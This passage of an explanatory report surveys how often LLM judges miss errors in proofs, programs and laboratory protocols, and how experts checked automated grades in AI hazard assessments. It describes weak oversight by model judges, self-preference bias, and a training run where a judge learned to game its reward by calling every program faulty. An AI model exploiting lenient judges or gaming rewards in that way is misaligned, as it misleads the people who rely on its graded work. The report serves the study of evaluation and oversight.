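| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 90.5% | 52.5% | 49 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.3% | 77.2% | 39.9% | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 58.9% | 25.9% | 106 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 20.3% | 12.0% | 167 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 173 |

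GPT-4.1's verdicts would put the generators' success rate at 84%, when the true rate was 21%. GPT-5's verdicts would put it at 23%, which is close to the true rate partly because GPT-5's 10 misses and 6 false alarms nearly cancel out.

False alarms were less of a problem than misses. Even the strictest judge in the table accepted 81% of the sound solutions, and the weaker judges labelled nearly every step as correct. Pandit and colleagues note that the judges' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics problems.

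A judge's size predicted its performance poorly. The small model gpt-oss-20B had a step-level balanced accuracy of 75.2%, well below GPT-5's 86.5% but far above GPT-4.1's 56.2%. One likely reason it outperformed GPT-4.1 is that it reasons at length before it answers, while GPT-4.1 does not.

Pandit and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning by changing how much of it gpt-oss-20B did. They scored it by balanced F1, which is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of sound items accepted:

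balanced F1 = 2 × catch rate × acceptance rate / (catch rate + acceptance rate)

This measure is low if either rate is low, so GPT-4.1 scored only 24.7 at the step level. gpt-oss-20B scored 70.9 at its highest reasoning setting and 59.7 at its lowest.

Judges rejected flawed solutions more often than they located the first error. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the flawed solutions but named the first wrong step in only 62.7%. Faulting any step counted as a rejection, even if it was the wrong step. Some of the gap came from the prompt, because GPT-5 located the first error more accurately when it labelled every step than when it named just one. Even so, a correct rejection may come with the wrong reason, which matters to an assessor who wants to know why a plan fails.

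The errors in this test arose naturally. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to show that two polynomials were identical, but showed only that they were equal at a single point. Different polynomials can be equal at a point, so the conclusion did not follow. The annotators marked the step as wrong, but the judge Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap. It accepted incomplete arguments in several of the solutions that Pandit and colleagues examined.

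*Hard2Verify* counts an unjustified step in a proof as wrong, but a step in a plan may work even if the generator has not justified it. Some of the judges' misses may therefore be harmless for an assessor who only needs to know whether a plan would work.

The results partly support the finding that stronger generators' errors are harder to catch. As judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught the errors of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, most easily. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors, even though more of GPT-5's solutions were sound. Gemini was judging its own errors in this case, and Lu and colleagues found that training a model to reason can strengthen its bias towards solutions like its own.

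Many of the same models had done much better on ProcessBench, an earlier test published by Zheng and colleagues in 2024. Judges also had to find the first error in a solution, but the problems were easier and the generators weaker. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced F1 of 58.0 on ProcessBench and only 2.5 on *Hard2Verify*. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, fell from 78.3 to 37.3. *Hard2Verify* also had far more problems that called for a full proof, so the drop cannot be attributed to stronger generators alone.

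Pandit and colleagues also compared how well the three generators solved problems with how well they checked their own solutions. For nearly every problem, a model labelled a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. Pandit and colleagues take this as a hopeful sign that a judge may not need to be as strong as the generator.

However, a judge can easily beat the solve rate. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that are right, so its checking score equals the solve rate. A judge scores higher than that if the number of wrong steps it catches exceeds the number of right steps it rejects. Over the whole benchmark, GPT-4.1 labelled about 63% of steps correctly, more than the 58% that were right, but it missed 86% of the wrong ones.

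### Judges released in 2026

Newer judges still miss about 20% to 60% of the errors in advanced mathematics, depending on the judge and the test. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports step-level results on *Hard2Verify* for several models released in 2026. GPT-5.4 had the highest balanced F1, at 83.9, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 69.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 at 69.4. Opus 4.6 caught 62.5% of the wrong steps, and its other scores imply that it accepted about 90% of the correct ones.

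These scores are no better than the best from 2025, when GPT-5 scored 85.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1. The two studies may have used different prompts and settings, and each score is based on only about 200 solutions, so small differences mean little. But the solutions still came from 2025 models, which should have given the newer judges an advantage.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests models on writing and checking advanced proofs, found lower catch rates. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs but caught only 37.9% of invalid ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% and caught 49.0%. Opus 4.8 missed more invalid proofs even though it was the better of the two at writing proofs.

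Catch rates fell further, by 12.3 points on average, when a judge also had to identify the error correctly. On this stricter measure, Opus 4.8 caught 35.0% of invalid proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 39.1%. The open model gpt-oss-120B caught 32.0%, although it rejected 79.7% of the flawed solutions in *Hard2Verify*, where it did not have to give the right reason. A judge's catch rate may therefore be far higher on one test than on another, even in the same subject.

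Cheap judges may not be much less accurate overall than expensive ones. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares small open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on Olympiad proofs, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) cites a gap of about 10% for cheap judges without reference solutions. The gap in catch rate may be larger. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differ by about 4 points in balanced accuracy but 11 points in catch rate.

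In *LemmaBench* (2026), experts reviewed 44 proofs of research-level mathematics that a judge had accepted. The experts confirmed 67% to 83% of the proofs, depending on which model generated them, so between a sixth and a third were wrong. The judge accepted these even though it tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that a human reader would consider insignificant.

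## How many errors weaker judges miss in code

Annotators needed about 90 minutes to grade each proof in *Hard2Verify*, but a computer can grade a program in seconds by running it on inputs with known results, as Gozel's hidden tests did. So researchers can have a judge read thousands of programs without running them and count how many faulty ones it accepts. Programs also depend on every part being correct, since one wrong character can stop the whole program from running.

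Hidden tests are sometimes wrong. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few cases in which a judge correctly rejected a program that had passed the tests. Tests can also reject correct programs. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, used 257 problems that don't state the function name that the tests call. When Fetanat added the names, the share of these problems that a small model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 12% to 79%.

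### Judges that only read the program

Besides the commit-first experiments, Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, write programs for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. About 70% of the usable programs failed the hidden tests. Qwen3-1.7B accepted 45% of its own faulty programs. Two models several times larger also judged them, and Gemma-3-12B accepted 60% while Qwen3-8B accepted 26%. All three judges accepted 16% of the faulty programs, more than twice the share expected if their mistakes were independent.

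The more attempts a generator gets, the more chances a judge has to accept a faulty program. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs per problem and then, acting as judge, pick one that it accepted. It found such a program for about 88% of the problems, but only 29% of its picks worked, compared with 27% for a single attempt. An assessor who counts a task as solved if the judge accepts any of several attempts will have the same problem.

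Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found much lower miss rates, but their judges also rejected many correct programs. They collected over 700 short programming tasks, each with one correct program and one containing a known bug, and asked five models whether each program met the requirement. On HumanEval, a widely used set of such tasks, GPT-4o missed 2% of the bugs and rejected 26% of the correct programs, while Llama-3.1-8B missed 17% and rejected 57%. On QuixBugs, a smaller set of faulty algorithms, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B missed 40% of the bugs and rejected 40% of the correct programs.

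A high catch rate can therefore come from rejecting nearly everything. When Jin and Chen asked for an explanation with each verdict, Llama-3.1-8B caught 99.6% of the bugs in another set, MBPP, but rejected 92% of the correct programs. Its balanced accuracy was 54%, barely above chance. In Zhou's experiment, the same model accepted 92% of faulty programs under one prompt. Under a stricter prompt, it accepted none of them but also rejected 90% of the correct programs.

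Most of the bugs in Jin and Chen's tasks were seeded, while the errors in Zhou's experiment were natural, which may explain part of the difference in miss rates. Whether a person or a model wrote the program may also matter. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge*, the judges consistently underrated code written by people and tended to overrate code written by models. People wrote many of the correct programs in the older benchmarks, so judges may raise fewer false alarms on model-written code than they did in those benchmarks, and miss more of its errors.

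### One extra bracket

An extra bracket in a Python program is about as clear as a critical error gets, because it stops the file from running. Fetanat tested how sensitive a judge is to this error. Qwen-2.5-7B had written 32 programs for each of 421 problems. Fetanat added one extra bracket to each of a growing share of the programs and had Qwen-2.5-72B judge them all again.

This judge was ten times the size of the generator, and its prompt included a correct solution. However, it had to answer with a single character and could not reason first.

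When about 60% of the programs contained the bracket, the share the judge accepted fell only from 84.0% to 69.2%. Fetanat also calculated the result with a gate that rejects any program Python's syntax checker cannot read, and the share then fell from 83.7% to 33.6%.

These figures allow an estimate of how often the judge overlooked the bracket. The exact share of altered programs was 59.6%. If Fetanat chose them at random, the 40.4% left intact would contribute 84.0% × 40.4%, or 33.9 percentage points, to the judge's acceptance rate. The other 35.3 points would then come from broken programs. If those programs had been intact, they would have contributed 84.0% × 59.6%, or 50.1 points. The judge therefore still accepted about 70% (35.3/50.1) of the broken programs it would have accepted intact.

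The published results support the assumption of random choice. If the choice had nothing to do with the judge's opinion, the gated acceptance rate should fall in proportion to the share of programs that Python can read, which fell from 99.5% to 39.9%. That predicts a rate of 83.7% × 39.9/99.5, or 33.6%, which is what Fetanat reports.

The estimate also assumes that a bracket never turned a rejection into an acceptance. Fetanat's test with nearly all the programs altered gives limits that don't depend on this assumption. The judge accepted 84.1% of those programs before the change and 60.2% afterwards, so it still accepted at most 60.2/84.1, or 72%, of the programs it had accepted before. The share would be as low as 53% if the judge had also switched to accepting every program it had previously rejected, but a bracket is unlikely to have that effect. The estimate of 70% is therefore close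 to the maximum, and probably close to the true share.

The judge caught about 40% of the broken programs, even with the correct solution in the prompt. It may have detected some of the other bracket errors and treated them as harmless slips, but an assessor would get the same wrong grade either way.

Fetanat got the idea for this test from a real failure. Two further-trained versions of the generator produced programs that Python could not read in 63% and 67% of attempts, for reasons Fetanat could not establish. As in the bracket test, the larger judge caught fewer errors. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted about 60% of the unreadable programs, much as it had in that test, while the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B accepted only 28% to 30%. The smaller judge accepted nearly as many of the readable programs as the larger one did.

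With 128 attempts per problem, the larger judge accepted at least one program from the more damaged version on 96.4% of the problems. The syntax gate reduced this to 66.5%. Since the gate needs no judgement and takes almost no compute, an assessor should run any such check before using a judge. But the gate only catches programs that cannot run at all, so it misses those that run but give wrong results.

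### Judges that can run the program

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) required judges to support a rejection with evidence. The judge receives a contest problem and one program, but not the hidden tests or a correct solution. It returns a verdict, an explanation and, if it suspects a fault, a short script that prints an input meant to make the program fail. A separate system checks that the problem's rules allow this input and runs the program on it. The program counts as broken if it crashes, takes too long or gives a wrong result.

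Deng and colleagues had some judges only read the code and gave others a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could run the program and try their own inputs. They compared the two conditions on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also trained the Qwen model for this task and called the result Arbiter.

One of their tests, USACO-Judge, has 900 programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. People wrote some of the programs, and models wrote the rest. Those models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are probably stronger than the two open judges. A third of the programs passed the official tests. The table gives percentages for the easier problems first, then the harder ones. The rejection rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance figures.

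| Judge | Faulty programs rejected | Faulty programs broken | Sound programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, reading only | 74 / 85 | 32 / 22 | 51 / 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, with sandbox | 88 / 67 | 79 / 46 | 82 / 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading only | 71 / 78 | 55 / 42 | 83 / 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with sandbox | 94 / 73 | 93 / 65 | 100 / 86 |
| Arbiter, with sandbox | 99 / 93 | 97 / 79 | 85 / 67 |
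| GPT-5.5, reading only | 93 / 96 | 91 / 92 | 97 / 80 |

On the easier problems, the sandbox raised the catch rate of both open models, by about 13 points for Qwen and 24 for DeepSeek. On the harder problems, it lowered the catch rate but raised balanced accuracy, from about 55% to 64% for Qwen and from about 64% to 80% for DeepSeek. Qwen's catch rate on these problems had been higher without the sandbox because, when it could only read the code, it rejected almost everything, including 75% of the sound programs.

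The share of programs the judges broke is a better measure of what they found. It more than doubled for Qwen on both groups of problems. Across USACO-Judge and a second test, UOJ-Bench, it rose from 16% to 41%.

UOJ-Bench shows why the verdict alone can mislead. All 1,525 of its programs are faulty, so a judge that always rejects would have a perfect catch rate. The harder part consists of programs that passed the standard tests but later failed on an input another user found. Qwen rejected 88% of these by reading alone but found an input that made the program fail for only 11%. With the sandbox, it rejected 67% and found such an input for 31%.

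A weak judge may accept more faulty programs when it has a sandbox, because it may test only inputs that the program handles correctly and then conclude that the program works. Some of the fall in catch rates also seems to come from reviews that ended without a verdict.

Training helped a great deal, but only when Deng and colleagues rewarded the judge for finding inputs that broke the program. In a trial that rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge almost stopped using the sandbox, and its accuracy on new programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could earn most of the reward by guessing that every program was faulty. When training Arbiter, they gave only 0.05 points out of 1 for a correct rejection and 0.75 for an input that broke the program. Arbiter broke 63% of the faulty programs across both tests, compared with 41% for the untrained model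 with the same sandbox.

When Arbiter judged programs from two other Qwen models on different problem sets, it still accepted 3.6% of the smaller model's faulty programs and 6.3% of the larger model's. It also rejected about 11% to 12% of their sound programs.

Tests can also outperform a judge when the judge doesn't design them. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) compares three judges based on Claude Haiku with an automatic check that uses tests. When each judge kept the same share of answers as the check, the judges let through wrong answers at rates of 1.1%, 3.5% and 1.4%, compared with 0.2%, 0.1% and 0.0% for the check.

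### What execution replaces

A judge that only reads a program has to predict what it will do. Running the program shows what it does, and a valid input that breaks it proves that it is faulty, however weak the judge that found the input. A critic such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs, can point to a fault, but the judge must still decide whether the criticism is right. Commit-first judging relies on the judge's own answer, which may also be wrong.

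One program that Deng and colleagues describe got a perfect score on the official tests. It had to build a list of numbers within certain limits, and it used zero to mean that no minimum had been set, even though zero was also a valid minimum. Arbiter identified this bug and tested the program on a case that required a list of one number with a minimum of zero. The program reported that no such list existed, although a list containing only a zero would have been correct.

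Running the program confirmed the fault, but Arbiter first had to think of that input and know the right answer. Running code therefore replaces only part of a judge's skill. GPT-5.5 broke 92% of the faulty programs on the harder USACO problems by reading alone, while Qwen broke only 46% with a sandbox. A judge can sometimes avoid finding a clever input by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its results with the program's on thousands of random inputs, as Arbiter did on one problem with 100,000 inputs.

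An input that breaks the program is also some evidence that the judge rejected it for the right reason, which the judges in *Hard2Verify* often failed to do. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations. Where an explanation came with an input and the program could run, the input broke the program for 72% of the correct explanations and 10% of the incorrect or empty ones.

Whichever judge the assessor uses, a script can do the same for parts of a written plan, for example by looking up a train in the timetable or redoing a calculation.

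Other faults appear only when someone carries out the plan. A bread recipe may contain no contradictions or arithmetic errors but still give the dough too little time to rise, and the only direct test is to bake the bread. Laboratory protocols, building repairs and training programmes have similar faults, and testing them can take weeks and cost far more than running a program. A simulation helps only if its designers included the feature that makes the plan fail. Assessors must not test a plan to do something dangerous, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge or on references from experts.

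## How many errors judges miss in laboratory protocols

A laboratory protocol lists the materials and steps for an experiment, with quantities, times and temperatures. Testing a protocol by running it is slow, and a sound protocol can still fail if it is carried out badly. Comparing it with a published protocol isn't conclusive either. Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioPRM* that a protocol may differ from a reference and still be valid, because there is often more than one legitimate way to do an experiment.

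Protocols also leave out much of what makes them work. An experienced scientist knows how vigorously to mix, what a sample should look like halfway through and which delays do no harm, but few protocols include all of this. Singhal writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that "knowing biology and doing biology are different things", since a textbook can explain a technique but can't teach anyone to work out why it failed. Judges learn mostly from text, so they probably lack this practical knowledge too.

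Wrong quantities are especially hard to detect because they read as fluently as correct ones. A bread recipe that calls for 100 grams of salt instead of 10 contains no contradiction or odd wording. A judge will catch the error only if it can estimate how much salt a loaf needs.

### Seeded errors in short protocols

Shao and colleagues took protocols from the published dataset SciRecipe and two public collections of laboratory methods. Language models put each protocol into a fixed format, made damaged copies and labelled the damaged steps. A damaged step had the wrong action, material or value, or relied on something that no earlier step had prepared. In one example from computer analysis of DNA data, a step that should have compared sequencing data with a draft genome instead compared the draft with itself.

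Two reviewers with biological expertise checked each protocol from the public collections, but nobody checked the SciRecipe copies by hand. The finished test set has 2,649 protocols. About half are flawed, and nearly all of the flawed ones have a single error. The protocols are short, averaging 4.4 steps with a maximum of seven.

Shao and colleagues asked the general-purpose judges two separate questions, whether a particular step was correct given the whole protocol and whether the protocol as a whole contained a substantive error. The judges accessed through online services were told to answer with a single digit and no written reasoning. The table gives percentages for five of the general-purpose judges and for BioPRM, a judge that Shao and colleagues trained for this task.

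| Judge | Flawed steps caught | Sound steps rejected | Flawed protocols caught | Sound protocols rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-luna | 57 | 8 | 75 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 | 11 | 76 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59 | 18 | 73 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51 | 3 | 51 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| BioPRM | 70 | 2 | 80 | 9 |

GPT-6-luna, from OpenAI, missed 43% of the flawed steps. It also wrongly rejected 8% of the sound steps. Sound steps outnumber flawed ones by nearly eight to one in the test set, and only 41% of the steps it rejected were flawed. It labelled 88.3% of steps correctly, slightly fewer than the 88.5% a judge would get right by accepting every step.

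When asked about the whole protocol, GPT-6-luna caught 75% of the flawed protocols but also rejected 43% of the sound ones. Qwen3.8-flash-next caught only half of the flawed ones but rejected far fewer sound ones, so its balanced accuracy was higher (about 71% compared with 66%). An assessor who most wants to avoid missing a critical error might still prefer GPT-6-luna and have a person review its rejections.

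These percentages are less precise than the size of the test set suggests. GPT-6-luna's percentages exactly match 85 of 113 flawed protocols and 65 of 152 sound ones, so it seems to have graded only about a tenth of the test set, although Shao and colleagues present all the results as coming from the same test set. With 113 flawed protocols, the margin of error on its catch rate is about plus or minus 8 points. The other judges that they reached through online services probably graded samples of similar size or smaller, based on their results.

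Llama-3.1-8B's catch rate of 9% depends partly on its pass mark, which Shao and colleagues set to keep false alarms below 5%. A stricter pass mark would have raised the catch rate, but no pass mark would have made the model a good judge. Given one flawed and one sound protocol at random, it rated the flawed one as more suspicious only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

BioPRM has the same number of parameters as that judge. Shao and colleagues started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already wrote structured protocols, and trained it on about 22,000 sound and damaged ones. It rated the flawed protocol as more suspicious 92% of the time, so a small model can do this task well after training. But some of the gain may come from learning to recognize the seeding models' edits, and Shao and colleagues did not test it on natural errors. It had the most trouble with steps that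 relied on something missing, catching and correctly classifying only 49% of those errors.

### From four steps to twenty

Short protocols give a judge few chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose an assessor has GPT-6-luna check each step of a sound 20-step protocol and rejects the protocol if any step fails. With a false alarm rate of 8.4% per step, and false alarms that occur independently, the chance of rejecting the protocol is

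1 − (1 − 0.084)²⁰ ≈ 0.83

The assessor would reject about 83% of the sound protocols. If the false alarms clustered in certain protocols, the share would be lower.

The 43% in the table measures something different from this figure. Shao and colleagues got it by asking a separate question about the whole protocol, not by adding up step verdicts, and it applies to protocols with about four steps. For a protocol of that length, the formula gives about 32%, so GPT-6-luna raised more false alarms when it judged the whole protocol than its step verdicts would have produced. The prompts may explain part of the difference. The step prompt ended by telling the judge to accept the step unless it had a sufficient basis for finding a substantive error, and the whole-protocol prompt had no similar sentence.

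Checking step by step also inflates the catch rate for long protocols. If one of 20 steps is wrong, GPT-6-luna has a 57% chance of catching it, but it may also reject the protocol because of one of the 19 sound steps, which raises its catch rate to about 92%. It would also reject 83% of sound protocols, so its balanced accuracy would be only about 55%. In more than a third of its correct rejections, it would have accepted the step that was actually wrong.

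To reject fewer than 10% of sound 20-step protocols, a judge could wrongly reject only about 0.5% of correct steps. Even BioPRM, which wrongly rejects 1.6%, would reject about 28% of these protocols. It would be more practical for an expert to review the rejected steps, since GPT-6-luna would reject fewer than two per sound 20-step protocol. The expert would remove many of the false alarms but would not see the 43% of wrong steps that the judge accepted.

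### Naming the mistake

Scores are much lower when a model has to say what the mistake is. In BioLP-bench (Ivanov, 2024), a model reads a protocol for a common biological technique and has to identify the mistake that would make the experiment fail. The protocol also contains harmless changes, so the model has to distinguish critical errors from minor ones, as an assessor must. Another model grades the free-text answers, so the scores depend partly on the grader.

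Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives BioLP-bench scores for four open models from 2025. Qwen3-Coder scored 12.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 15.9%, Meta's Code World Model 17.7% and gpt-oss-120b 25.0%, with margins of error of 2 to 3 points. Even the best model failed on three-quarters of the protocols. Size was again a poor predictor of performance, as Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, scored lower than the Code World Model, with 32 billion.

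Another test, ProtocolQA, shows how much easier it is to recognise the right answer than to produce it. Each question describes the failed result of a published protocol with a serious error added, and the test-taker must work out how to fix the procedure. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on 108 multiple-choice questions, while human participants scored 79%. Without the answer options, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 44% on 108 ProtocolQA questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI compares this with 54%, the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates. The two results may come from different versions of the model, but most of the gap is probably due to the missing options, which a judge grading a new plan wouldn't have either.

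ProtocolQA uses published protocols, which a model may remember from training. OpenAI avoided this in TroubleshootingBench by having scientists write down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a scientist had adapted a procedure from a publication, several steps had to differ substantially from the original. The scientists then wrote three questions for each of 52 protocols, 156 in all. Each question introduces a subtle or realistic mistake in carrying out the protocol and describes the failed result.

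Twelve other experts with doctorates took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna both scored higher, but a model can exceed this threshold and still fail more than half of the questions. The low human score also means that one expert's approval is weak evidence that a protocol has no errors of this kind, which matters to an assessor who plans to check a judge against experts.

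ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both describe the failed result, which shows the model that there is an error and what its effects were. A judge reading an untried plan doesn't have this information, so it would probably find fewer of the same errors.

### Errors in students' protocols

Li and colleagues tested models on natural errors as well as seeded ones. They seeded errors in 2,000 protocols, 500 for each of four types: a replaced value or material, a deleted step, a contradiction between two distant steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. The natural errors come from 259 protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts found these errors and wrote the corrections.

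Models had to name the type of error and repair the protocol. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro compared each repair with the reference correction and gave it 0, 1 or 2 points, which Li and colleagues converted to a scale of 0 to 100. Experts also scored 30% of the responses, and their average scores were within 2 points of the two graders' averages.

The next table compares three systems, all based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. LabCompiler has the model check its own repair and revise it if needed. The last version also gives the model notes drawn from 400 other seeded errors.

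| System | Type named correctly (%), seeded / students' | Repair score, seeded / students' |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8 / 43.6 | 35.9 / 39.5 |
| LabCompiler | 66.9 / 54.4 | 46.9 / 45.8 |
| LabCompiler with notes | 77.6 / 76.8 | 54.0 / 55.5 |

Without the notes, both systems classified the students' errors less accurately than the seeded ones, by 7 and 12 points, but repaired both kinds about equally well. The results don't clearly show that natural errors are harder. The two sets may have had different mixes of error types. The experts also kept only protocols with one clear main defect, which probably removed the most confusing cases.

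The type of seeded error made a large difference. Claude Opus 5 correctly classified 79% of replaced values and materials and 78% of deleted steps, but only 54% of contradictions and 47% of vague instructions. Its repair score was 39 for deleted steps, compared with 61 for replacements, so it often noticed that something was missing but couldn't restore it. A judge that only has to accept or reject a protocol doesn't need to repair it.

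The replacements could be blatant, which may explain the good result for them even if wrong quantities are generally hard to notice. In Li and colleagues' example, the temperature for a step drops from 37 °C to 4 °C. A strong generator is more likely to choose a wrong value that looks reasonable.

A vague instruction such as "add an appropriate amount" may be enough for someone who has done the procedure many times, but it can stop a beginner. An assessor therefore has to decide who is supposed to carry out the plan before labelling such a step a critical error.

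Every protocol in this benchmark contains an error, so it cannot show how often a model would raise a false alarm.

### Would a frontier model's errors be harder to catch?

People wrote most of the protocols in these tests, and a researcher or a language model added the errors later. The natural errors in *LabCompiler* came from students. The tests therefore measure whether a model can find errors in human-written protocols, not how well a weaker judge grades a stronger model's work. Judges would probably catch a smaller share of a frontier model's natural errors.

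A seeded error usually conflicts with the text around it. In most of the damaged protocols that Shao and colleagues used for training, only one field of one step was changed, so the later steps still assume the original version. A generator that gets a fact wrong would write the rest of the protocol to match, leaving no such conflict, as in the mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues studied.

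The seeding model also made the change deliberately, so at least one model could recognise it as wrong. A frontier model more often doesn't recognise its natural errors, and a weaker judge may well make the same mistake. If the original protocol is public, the judge may also have memorised the correct version, which isn't possible for a new plan.

But the test may understate how well judges would catch flawed plans. Language models made and labelled the errors in *BioPRM*, and a few of the changes may be harmless. A judge that correctly accepts a harmless change is counted as missing an error. The judges would probably also have done better if they had been allowed to write out their reasoning, since gpt-oss-20B did much better on proofs when it reasoned for longer. Finally, a model's plan may contain several errors, and the judge has to find only one. If it had a 57% chance of catching each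 error independently, it would catch at least one of three errors 92% of the time.

This last advantage holds for weak generators but shrinks as they improve, because a strong generator leaves fewer errors. On balance, the catch rates in this section are probably too high for a frontier model's protocols, although better prompts could recover some of the difference. The false alarm rates may also be too high for these protocols, because judges tend to accept more of a strong generator's sound work.

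A direct test would start with protocols for harmless techniques that a frontier model wrote from scratch. Several experts would mark every step without seeing the judges' verdicts, and a laboratory would run a sample of the protocols, since experts also miss errors. The researchers would then seed errors into some of the sound protocols and give the same judges both the protocols with natural errors and those with seeded errors. Because the same model would have written all the protocols, any gap in catch rates would come from the errors, not the writing style. The test would need about 130 flawed protocols of each kind to reliably detect a drop in the catch rate from 57% to 40%. Repeating it with a weaker generator would show whether the gap widens as generators improve.

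## What happened when experts checked automated grades in hazard assessments

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a small version of the missing experiment. It had models write long laboratory plans, had other models grade them, and sent some of the accepted plans to experts. Any errors in the plans were the models' own, not inserted for the test. In one task, the experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the plans they checked.

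Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe this work in *Long-Form Tasks*. It is now mainly of historical interest, because they wrote the paper before the institute dropped the name AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and the best generator they tested was OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024. They don't name the grading models, so it is unclear whether the judges were weaker than the generators.

### A rubric that stops at the first failure

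The most direct way to test whether a model helps people with laboratory work is to give it to one group but not another and compare the results. Such trials are slow and expensive. As a cheaper substitute, the institute asked models for step-by-step plans that would take an expert several hours to write. One task was to plan how to make petunias resistant to a pesticide without letting the change spread to other plants.

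Many different plans could work, so the judge graded each one against an expert-written rubric with levels from 0 to 10. Each level included all the requirements of the levels below it. The judge started at the bottom and stopped at the first unmet requirement, so good work later in the plan could not make up for it. A plan that scored below 5 lacked something fundamental and would fail as written. The institute called plans that scored 5 or more "feasible".

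This rule suits a conjunctive task better than an average does, but it also makes a single lenient verdict very costly. Pencharz and colleagues describe two plans that both score 2 because they lack the same critical component. With that component, one would have scored 3 and the other 8. If a judge overlooks the gap in the second plan, a plan that would fail jumps from 2 to 8 and counts as feasible. (The institute also gave partial credit, with 1 to 4 points per requirement, to separate such plans.)

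The judge graded every plan ten times, and the institute took the median score. The median removes occasional slips but not a consistent bias. If a judge overlooks a missing component in 30% of its runs, independently each time, it has only about a 5% chance of overlooking it in at least six of the ten runs. If it overlooks the component in 70% of its runs, that chance is 85%.

The institute randomly selected five plans per task from those the judge had rated feasible and asked two experts to grade them.

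### Fatal flaws or one strict requirement?

On the petunia task, the judge rated 86% of o1-preview's plans feasible, and 61% of those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second-best generator. The experts' scores are not enough to show that most of these plans had a fatal flaw.

Experts often gave a plan a lower score because it gave only the general type of a component when the rubric required its exact name. The judge tended to accept the general type, but the experts followed the rubric closely and did not use their own discretion. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the component makes the plan any more likely to work.

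Whether a general name is acceptable depends partly on who will use the plan, as with the vague instructions in students' protocols. Pencharz and colleagues suggest dropping the requirement for a specific name if experts agree that it is unnecessary, and otherwise stating in the rubric that a general name is wrong. They found such problems hard to foresee, because new ones appear as newer models write more detailed plans.

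The judge also sometimes gave credit for information that was not in the plan, and it could not check facts. Both faults could let real fatal errors through. But Pencharz and colleagues don't report how many of the lower scores had each cause, or how many plans fell below 5. A plan that dropped from 9 to 7 would still be feasible. So the check shows that the judge applied the rubric too leniently, but not how many of the accepted plans would have failed.

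The sample also seems to have been very small. Pencharz and colleagues don't say how many petunia plans the experts checked, but if it was only five, "more than 70%" must mean four or five of them. The 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99%. Even 11 out of 15 would give an interval of 45% to 92%.

The experts saw only accepted plans, so their check also cannot give the judge's catch rate or false alarm rate. Suppose, as an extreme reading of their result, that 70% of o1-preview's accepted plans were truly flawed. The judge accepted 86 of every 100 plans, so about 60 of those would be flawed. At most 14 more flawed plans could be among the rejected ones, so the judge missed at least 81% of the flawed plans (60 of 74). The experts would also report 70% for a judge that accepted only 10 plans in 100, 7 of them flawed. But that judge could have missed as few as 7% of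 the flawed plans, because all 90 rejected plans could be flawed too.

Li and colleagues avoided this problem in *LabCompiler* by having experts check a sample of responses for every model and type of error, whether the judges had scored them high or low. The sample included about 600 responses per model for the seeded errors alone. Two experts scored each response without knowing which model wrote it or how the judges had scored it. The experts' and judges' averages matched closely, but this could still hide scoring errors, because scores that are too high and scores that are too low cancel out.

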